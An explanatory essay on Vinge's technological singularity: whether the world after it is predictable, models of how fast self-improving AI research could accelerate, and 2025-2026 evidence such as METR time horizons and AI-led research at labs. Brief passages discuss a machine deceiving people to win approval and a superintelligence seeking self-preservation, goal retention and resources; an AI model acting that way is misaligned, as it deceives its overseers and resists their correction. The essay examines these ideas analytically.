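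Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the email discussion, tested the analogy by asking what insects can predict about people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps it when a human tries to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have lived alongside humans for thousands of years and have adapted to the few human habits that matter to them. People might likewise predict the few features of superhuman behavior that matter most to them. But the comparison also suggests that new superhuman behavior could catch people unprepared, since a cockroach's adaptation to kitchens doesn't prepare it for a new poison.

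The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that Vinge had put three separate claims under one name. Verticality means that technological progress becomes extremely fast, superintelligence means that minds much smarter than humans appear, and unpredictability means that people cannot know what comes afterward. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Bostrom also pointed out that the third claim is a strong one, because it means that people not only lack knowledge of the later world now but cannot get it. If so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell which present actions would help.

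Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought economic reasoning should explain some of the behavior of competing superintelligences. Above all, he expected that people could influence the first superintelligence's values, because they would build it or become it. It could then use advanced technology to reshape the world to suit those values. Someone who knew which values its makers were likely to choose could list a fairly small number of end states and expect history to settle into one of them. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis.

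Bostrom acknowledged that even if people knew a superintelligence wanted to maximize the total amount of pleasure, they might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, and they could not imagine what such intense pleasure would feel like. He accepted that superhumans might be as incomprehensible as Vinge thought in this last sense, but he denied that this would stop people from predicting a good deal of what superhumans did.

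Bostrom's prediction that superintelligences would expand through space conflicts with one of Vinge's ideas. Vinge had told Kelly that a singularity might explain why nobody has met any aliens, since advanced civilizations could become too strange to interact with. Expanding superintelligences would be hard to overlook, however strange they were. Astronomers have seen no sign of them, but this is weak evidence against Bostrom's prediction, because something spreading at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the first light from it.

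The physicist Michael Nielsen began with the meaning of "unpredictable". Few events are certain in advance, and a useful forecast only has to give some possibilities a higher probability than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By this standard, the future is unpredictable only if people have no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other. Nielsen thought it absurdly pessimistic to call the future unpredictable in this sense, even in a world run by machines.

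He suggested starting with what is impossible. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a signal faster than light could carry a message into the past, so physicists have good reason to think that no mind will ever send such a signal. In 1982 researchers used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without discovering new physics. Mathematics also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, a computer receives a short description of an enormous circuit and has to work out its output. However smart the programmer is, the time an ordinary computer needs grows exponentially with the length of the description.

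Nielsen admitted that limits like these may not be the interesting ones. They are little help in predicting how governments or economies would develop, which scientists forecast badly even for existing societies. He also doubted that smarter machines would necessarily take over. Humans never came to dominate bacteria, which mostly live in different niches, and machines might likewise prefer a niche that people do not occupy. Large parts of human life would then stay as predictable as before, so the first premise of Vinge's argument could also be false.

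### Does the claim put a stop to thinking?

Some critics worried more about the effect of Vinge's words than about whether he was right. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, had distinguished several versions of the singularity, and he considered the most dangerous one to be that in which humans turn into something completely different and unknowable. He complained that too many discussions of it ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world afterward, much as religious believers end a discussion by appealing to the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who criticized others for trying to make predictions.

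In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Stewart Brand (1999), the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, argued that once people treat the coming decades as unknowable, they see no point in patience. He said they then treat haste as a virtue and see conduct that would once have seemed reckless as decisive.

Leitl (1998) warned of the opposite danger in an email to the Extropians list. People who believe they can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth may commit themselves to a strategy that depends on a false forecast. He had a point, since Kurzweil's exact dates implied that people understood the growth of computing better than they did. But this is a reason to give forecasts wide margins of error and to prepare for several outcomes, and people still have to think about what might happen in order to choose those outcomes.

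Vinge never followed the strong claim in practice. In his 1993 paper, he named human extinction as one possible result and urged people to use their "freedom to establish initial conditions" so that events might go better. That advice makes sense only if people can at least roughly foresee the results of their actions.

### Vinge's replies

In his 1998 response to the critics, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still considered this mild version very credible. He intuitively favored the strong version too, but admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" for it.

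Over the previous five or ten years he had also come to see more merit in views like Hanson's. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part is probably small. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's and extraordinarily good unconscious intuition. People could imagine such a mind fairly well.

Vinge also conceded a point to Nielsen. He had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and people could measure success objectively. Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals would remain out of reach. Vinge's suggestion was itself a forecast about the world after the singularity, and by correcting it the two men showed that people can reason about that world.

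After Vinge replied, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of further progress. But Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines, so Hanson thought the main disagreement was about timing.

In later statements, Vinge moved between the mild claim and the strong one. His slides for a talk (Vinge, 2005) describe the world after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which is a matter of degree. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he called it "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". In March 2008, according to Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he was probably more convinced than most people that nobody could see past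 the event horizon.

In his 2010 talk, Vinge said people had not learned more about the world after the singularity, because the most important players in it would be beyond human intelligence. When asked whether people knew more about the years leading up to it, he answered "maybe yes".

He had made a good forecast about those years in his 1998 response. He expected that if engineers kept writing large programs as exact instructions, they would fail at very complex systems and the singularity would probably not happen. If they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology, he thought it probably would happen, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. Neural networks, a method of this second kind, began to spread rapidly fourteen years later.

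### The case for the wall

The best defense of Vinge is that the rules of chess define a player's goal, but no rules define the goals of a superhuman mind. Bostrom assumed that such a mind would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake, but that mistake is easier to make with neural networks than with the hand-written programs people had in mind in 1998. Developers train a network and then infer its goals from its behavior, and several goals can fit the same behavior. A machine whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to win their approval will act alike as long as helping is the easiest way to win approval. They will act differently once the second machine finds that it can deceive people, and a much smarter machine would find more opportunities to do so.

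Knowing a mind's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. Early humans craved sweet food because sugar is a source of energy. An observer who knew this could have predicted that their descendants would grow sugar cane, but probably not that they would invent diet soda, which satisfies the craving while supplying almost no energy. A more capable mind has more ways to satisfy its desires, so its past behavior is less useful for predicting which one it will choose.

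One answer is that some predictions do not require knowing a mind's final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that a mind can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal and acquires more resources. A forecaster can therefore expect a superintelligence to seek these things whatever else it wants, as a chess player can expect any strong opponent to protect the king. This would explain why Bostrom could predict that a superintelligence would expand into space without knowing what it would do there. But the forecast leaves out most of what people would like to know, including how much of the world such a mind would leave to them.

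Another defense is that forecasters may be unable to list the possible outcomes. Nielsen's idea of prediction works well when they can, as with two candidates in an election. A participant in the email discussion thought Vinge's real worry was that writers would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. People in 1798 could not predict 1898 either, but writers can imagine plausible futures even if they turn out to be wrong. If they could not do even that, a forecaster would, in Nielsen's terms, have to assign much of the probability to "something nobody has thought of", and could say nothing useful about that part.

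The objections from chess and physics do not refute this version of the wall, but it is a matter of degree and also applies to ordinary history. For example, nobody in 1798 listed electronics as a possibility. Superhuman minds would probably add unlisted possibilities much faster than people do, but the argument does not show that this would make the list useless. Vinge's milder wording, "less understandable", fits this conclusion better than "unknowable".

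### What black holes have to do with it

Part of the strong claim's appeal comes from physics. No light or other signal can escape from behind a black hole's boundary, the event horizon. In the equations of general relativity, the black hole's center is a singularity, where density becomes infinite. People discussing the future often confuse the horizon with the singularity, although the two pose different problems for a forecaster.

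Physicists can calculate what happens at a black hole's horizon and for some distance inside it. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, followed an imaginary observer who falls in with the collapsing matter. Past the horizon, the observer cannot turn back and is torn apart and crushed within a finite time. The black hole at the center of the galaxy M87 has a mass of about 6.5 billion suns, and a traveler could fall for up to 28 hours between its horizon and its center. The traveler would feel nothing in particular when crossing the horizon. People outside could never receive a message sent from inside the horizon, but they could predict the journey very well until near the end.

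In a black hole, the known laws of physics fail only at the center. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking's line that "our ability to predict the future would break down" there. Vinge's 1983 article compared the coming change to this center. "Event horizon" is therefore a poor name for his strong claim, because the laws of physics still hold beyond a horizon, even though people outside can't see what happens there.

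Vinge also used the comparison in a more modest way. In his response to the critics, he described a singularity as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one, even if nothing becomes infinite. Physicists treat the center of a black hole similarly, as a reason to look for a better theory.

Kurzweil used the black hole metaphor to argue against Vinge. In the 2001 essay he argued that human powers of abstraction reach past the singularity, and in the 2005 book he added that people had worked out many properties of black holes without ever having been inside one. He was right about black holes, but physicists could do this because they had a well-tested theory that covers both sides of the horizon. No comparable theory exists for minds. Existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics and the mathematics of computing, supports predictions about limits, but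 Kurzweil's most important prediction was about values. He expected the intelligence that emerged to go on representing human civilization. Abstraction alone cannot establish that, and he relied instead on his belief that people would merge with their machines.

### Would the horizon move?

Several commentators thought that the singularity would recede as people approached it, like the horizon ahead of a ship. In an exchange that den Otter (1998) quoted on the Extropians list, Michael Lorrey argued that people would become smarter as they neared the singularity and would therefore be able to imagine more. By his reasoning, the singularity is always in the future. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on who is looking.

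Moravec had made a similar objection in 1982, when Vinge first used the word "singularity" on a conference panel. Vinge recalled in the interview with Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the name. Moravec expected people who took part in the transition to find it smooth and intelligible, and he said, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge granted that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

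This horizon differs from a black hole's, which stays in place while a traveler crosses it. It also doesn't help someone making a forecast today. A person with an enhanced mind in 2045 may find the world of 2046 easy to follow, but nobody in 2005 had that person's abilities. And if the singularity means the arrival of the first minds smarter than humans, it can happen on a particular date even if people keep becoming able to see further ahead.

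Vinge (1998) agreed in an email that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he doubted that they would still be the same person. He had told Kelly that someone whose mind grew a billionfold would resemble their former self about as much as an adult resembles the fertilized cell they developed from. It would be odd to describe that development as widening the cell's horizons. If so, somebody would understand the new world, but it might not be anyone who was alive before the change.

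Moravec's plan also requires human minds to improve about as fast as machines do. By late 2026, AI had advanced much faster than any method of enhancing the brain itself. In a 1993 paper, Vinge counted a person working with a good computer as a partly amplified intelligence. In that sense, hundreds of millions of people had been amplified. They could get an AI system to explain its work, including proofs and programs they could not have produced. But an explanation after the fact is easier to get than a prediction, and its value depends on whether it is honest.

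## Does progress speed up once machines do the research?

The people whose work AI amplifies include the researchers who build the next AI systems. If AI comes to do most of that research itself, the result is the feedback loop that Good called an intelligence explosion. The three schools of thought about the singularity disagree about what happens to the growth curve after that.

### Why the strong claims conflict

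Kurzweil extended his curve straight through the event. He expected AI to match people in 2029, but his fitted formula has no bend there.

Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that extending Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The strong event horizon claim is that nobody can forecast 2099, because that would mean outguessing minds smarter than the forecaster. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is much too low, because machine researchers would work at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. These two claims also conflict, since predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence means forecasting what smarter minds will achieve.

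The modest claims of the three schools are compatible. A forecaster might predict the pace of research without predicting particular discoveries, just as a chess spectator can pick the winner without foreseeing the moves. So it makes sense to ask how much progress would speed up if machines took over the research.

### Two years, one year, six months

The simplest argument for a sharp bend comes from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes. Computing speed doubles every two years. More exactly, it doubles every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs, they get through two years of work in one calendar year once their chips are twice as fast. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on:

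2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. That November, someone wrote on the Extropians' email list, "Computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence."

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, turned the argument into an equation. Let y be the time the researchers have experienced, in years, and t the calendar time. With a two-year doubling time, their speed compared with a person's is 2^(y/2). Their own time passes at that speed, so

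dy/dt = 2^(y/2)

Speed therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own square. This is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity after 2.9 years. That is earlier than in the series because the researchers move to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish.

The record of Moore's law is no help in judging the argument. Human researchers have always thought at the same speed, so a law that runs on calendar years and one that runs on researchers' years fit the past equally well. Yudkowsky preferred the second because research causes the progress and the calendar does not. But the step from there to infinity needs several more assumptions:

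- Each doubling takes the same amount of work, however many came before it.
- The researchers' thinking speeds up exactly as much as the chips do.
- Their experiments, tools and factories speed up just as much.
- Chips can go on getting faster without reaching a physical limit.

Yudkowsky stated these openly and said the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". He also thought it left out the most interesting possibility, that the researchers would become smarter as well as faster.

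The last assumption affects how far the process goes but has little effect on its timing. The first ten doublings make chips about a thousand times faster and take 3.996 of the four years, so chips that could improve no further would still reach that limit within four years. A temporary obstacle would also cause little delay. Yudkowsky imagined progress stalling until a breakthrough that takes ten years of research. If the researchers were working 64 times as fast as people by then, the stall would last eight weeks.

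Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already reached an infinity by another route. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, assumed that machine researchers would become more numerous, not faster. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Solomonoff set A so that the human community alone would double x every four years. By the first equation, cheaper computing lets the same budget add more researchers. By the second, more researchers make computing cheaper faster. Together they give

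dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes growth roughly hyperbolic. If one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, this takes eleven years.

Solomonoff estimated that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would become a thousand times cheaper in forty years. The equivalent of 10,000 computer scientists would then cost $100 million in 2025. If people spent $10 million a year on such machines from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 2036. But he wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the computer science community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

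### Harder problems and fixed delays

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, Hanson challenged people who imagined an engineer repeatedly making itself 1 percent smarter, with every step as easy as the last. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first. For example, schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they do a job. For decades, computers had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because designing chips became harder at the same time.

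Suppose each doubling of speed takes q times as much work as the one before. Because the researchers are now twice as fast, it takes q/2 times as long. If q is less than two, the doublings still get shorter and add up to a finite time. Bloom and colleagues' measurements of falling research productivity in the chip industry imply that each doubling took about 15 percent more work than the last, or a q of about 1.15.

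| Assumption | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes the same work | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 15 percent more work each time | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | Infinite speed after 4.7 years |
| Twice as much work each time | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much work each time | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |
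| Same work, plus a fixed six-month wait | 2, 1.25, 0.88, 0.69 | Doubling time falls toward six months |

Needing 15 percent more work for each doubling is a serious problem when the researchers are human, because the industry has to keep hiring. It delays the point at which speed becomes infinite by only about eight months if the researchers themselves double in speed each time. Hanson was right that chips had become harder to improve, but the difficulty had not grown fast enough to stop this feedback loop.

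The last row of the table shows a better objection. In that row, six months of the first two years go to steps that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as building a factory or waiting for an experiment. Every later doubling therefore takes at least six months, so computing power never becomes infinite.

The philosopher Max More expected delays of this kind everywhere, because even a very fast thinker would have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganize their work first. More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". A surge could still be dramatic, since doubling every six months means millionfold growth per decade, far above anything in the record of computer prices.

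Hanson's other objection was that a single improvement in speed makes the economy larger once but doesn't make it grow faster afterward. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared a single improvement to buying one bond. If a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest, his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It grows exponentially only if he keeps reinvesting the interest. The two men disagreed about whether each improvement in AI would lead to further ones. When Yudkowsky published his equation, Hanson commented that it was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest models of economic growth include.

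The loop might also be nothing new. In a reply on the Extropians list, William Kitchen (1996) pointed out that engineers already used computers to design computers, using programs to lay out and simulate circuits. He expected machine researchers to shorten the doubling time and then leave it constant. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment. If Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could learn how they worked, he guessed that the doubling time would have fallen from eighteen months to seventeen. If the engineers had been programs running on those computers, they would have worked many times as fast. A reader objected that modern chips would be impossible to simulate on old computers, so Yudkowsky may have underestimated how much engineers already depended on them. Even so, speeding up one part of an engineer's job has much less effect than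 speeding up all of the engineer's thinking.

### The knife-edge

Without delays, growth in the table stays exponential only if difficulty rises by exactly a factor of two per doubling. Growth explodes if the factor is slightly smaller and slows down if it is slightly larger. The Australian economist John Quiggin noticed a similar balance in the whole economy. Writing as John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he asked what happens to economic growth if computing keeps getting cheaper.

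The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Suppose computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. With an elasticity of 1.5, people spend about 32 times as much on it. Computing becomes a growing share of the economy, which begins to grow at the pace of Moore's law. With an elasticity of 0.5, total spending falls to about 1/32 of its original level. Computing becomes almost free, and further improvements add almost nothing to growth. The economy continues to grow at about 3 percent a year only if the elasticity is very close to one.

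This is a problem for anyone who expects either business as usual or a singularity. Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above one and suggested it might stay near one if many tasks resemble weather forecasting, where each small improvement takes many times more computing.

Sales of AI chips now look like the high-elasticity case. Taken at face value, Epoch AI's growth rates for computing capacity sold and for performance per dollar give an elasticity of 2.3. The true figure is lower, because AI also became more useful while computing got cheaper, which raises demand at any price. Quiggin's argument is about spending and does not require machines to improve themselves, but it helps explain where the money for so many machine researchers could come from.

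### When the loop keeps itself going

David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis needs much stronger evidence than anyone has offered. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude greater. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for such acceleration by proposing that any rise in intelligence brings at least a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more gifted than the average person, helped create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that returns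 stay high through many rounds of improvement.

Bottlenecks are among his strongest reasons for doubt, because a single step that resists improvement can limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing has produced only steady gains in rating points. But this argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody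 knows which scale better reflects how useful a mind is for research.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state what the two sides disagree about. He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. It grows if k is above one and dies out if k is below one. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

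He described what each case might look like. If k is well below one, a lot of extra thinking achieves very little, and self-improvement dwindles. For example, if the return on work is its natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work return 6.9 units, and reinvesting those raises the return only to 6.91. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually makes the economy grow faster. If it is far above one, the first AI that can profitably improve itself soon surpasses people.

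Fermi's reactor also shows why delays matter. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below one. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like the reactor, while one that can improve by rewriting its own software might grow much faster.

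Yudkowsky based his argument for a high k on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so brains apparently did not become much harder to improve. But evolution can improve brains without any understanding of how they work, so its pace is weak evidence of how engineers, human or machine, would do.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separated three feedback loops by what the AI improves and gave their own rough odds that each loop alone would make progress accelerate.

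| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software, such as training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50 percent |
| Chip technology | Many months to make the new chips | 65 percent |
| Chip production, using robots | Years to build factories | 80 percent |

Progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. This is the same threshold as in the series, where each doubling has to take less than twice as much work as the last. For chips, Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which doubling the research effort led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. That means each doubling takes 15 percent more work than the last, the same figure implied by Bloom and colleagues' research.

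Software is much closer to the threshold. The best estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of effort, but the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either fizzle out or accelerate sharply. Even at 1.2, each doubling takes about 89 percent as long as the one before it. After ten doublings, progress would be about three times as fast, ignoring delays. That would be a large change, but much gentler than in the 1996 series. The software loop could still run for a long time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could be worth up to thirteen orders of magnitude of extra computing power before it reached its limits. Their odds leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

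### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began an essay with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He seems to have meant that there was no turning back. He did not mean Vinge's limit of prediction, because he went on to forecast that AI would probably find new insights in 2026 and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. But in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal that makes sense only if AI companies can still stop. He proposed that they commit to stopping at common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

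The claim that the takeoff has started is easier to test. The best-known measure is the time horizon, used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026. Thorstad had challenged believers in the singularity to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and the time horizon is a good candidate.

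Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gave the same rate and compared it with about threefold a year before 2024. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, took up a sizable part of spending on computing. By November 2026 the pace had not slowed, but it had not clearly increased during the year either. Developers were spending several times more on training each year, so the rapid growth could come from higher spending as easily as from AI doing research.

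The tasks with the longest horizons have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Research also requires deciding what to study, and that step could come to delay all the others.

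The sharpest acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

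A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered an ordinary explanation for the steep fall. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect all at once, and the company could also use computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the fall is a one-time catch-up and will flatten.

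Other measures partly support this view. METR found that general indexes of model ability did not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss figures, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, noted that loss does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A sudden fall in loss is therefore poor evidence that ability rose suddenly, and even weaker evidence that AI caused it.

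The companies' own figures measure the loop more directly. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Extra spending alone would not shift so much research to machines. But these figures don't measure how fast the field advances. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. For a larger effect, AI would have to speed up the work that people still lead.

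METR examined that larger effect inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. This is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, and METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

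*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes by another pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, offers a rival interpretation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have helped much. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. In that case its pace should stay at the new level, whereas it should keep rising if AI is speeding up its own development.

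In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A doubling of speed without more computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but experiments, which need a great deal of computing power, could still become the bottleneck later.

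A company could test whether AI causes the speed-up by giving some research teams, chosen at random, less AI help than others and comparing their progress on equal computing budgets. The results would show an intelligence explosion only if the lead of the teams with full help kept growing with each new generation of models, even with no increase in their budgets.
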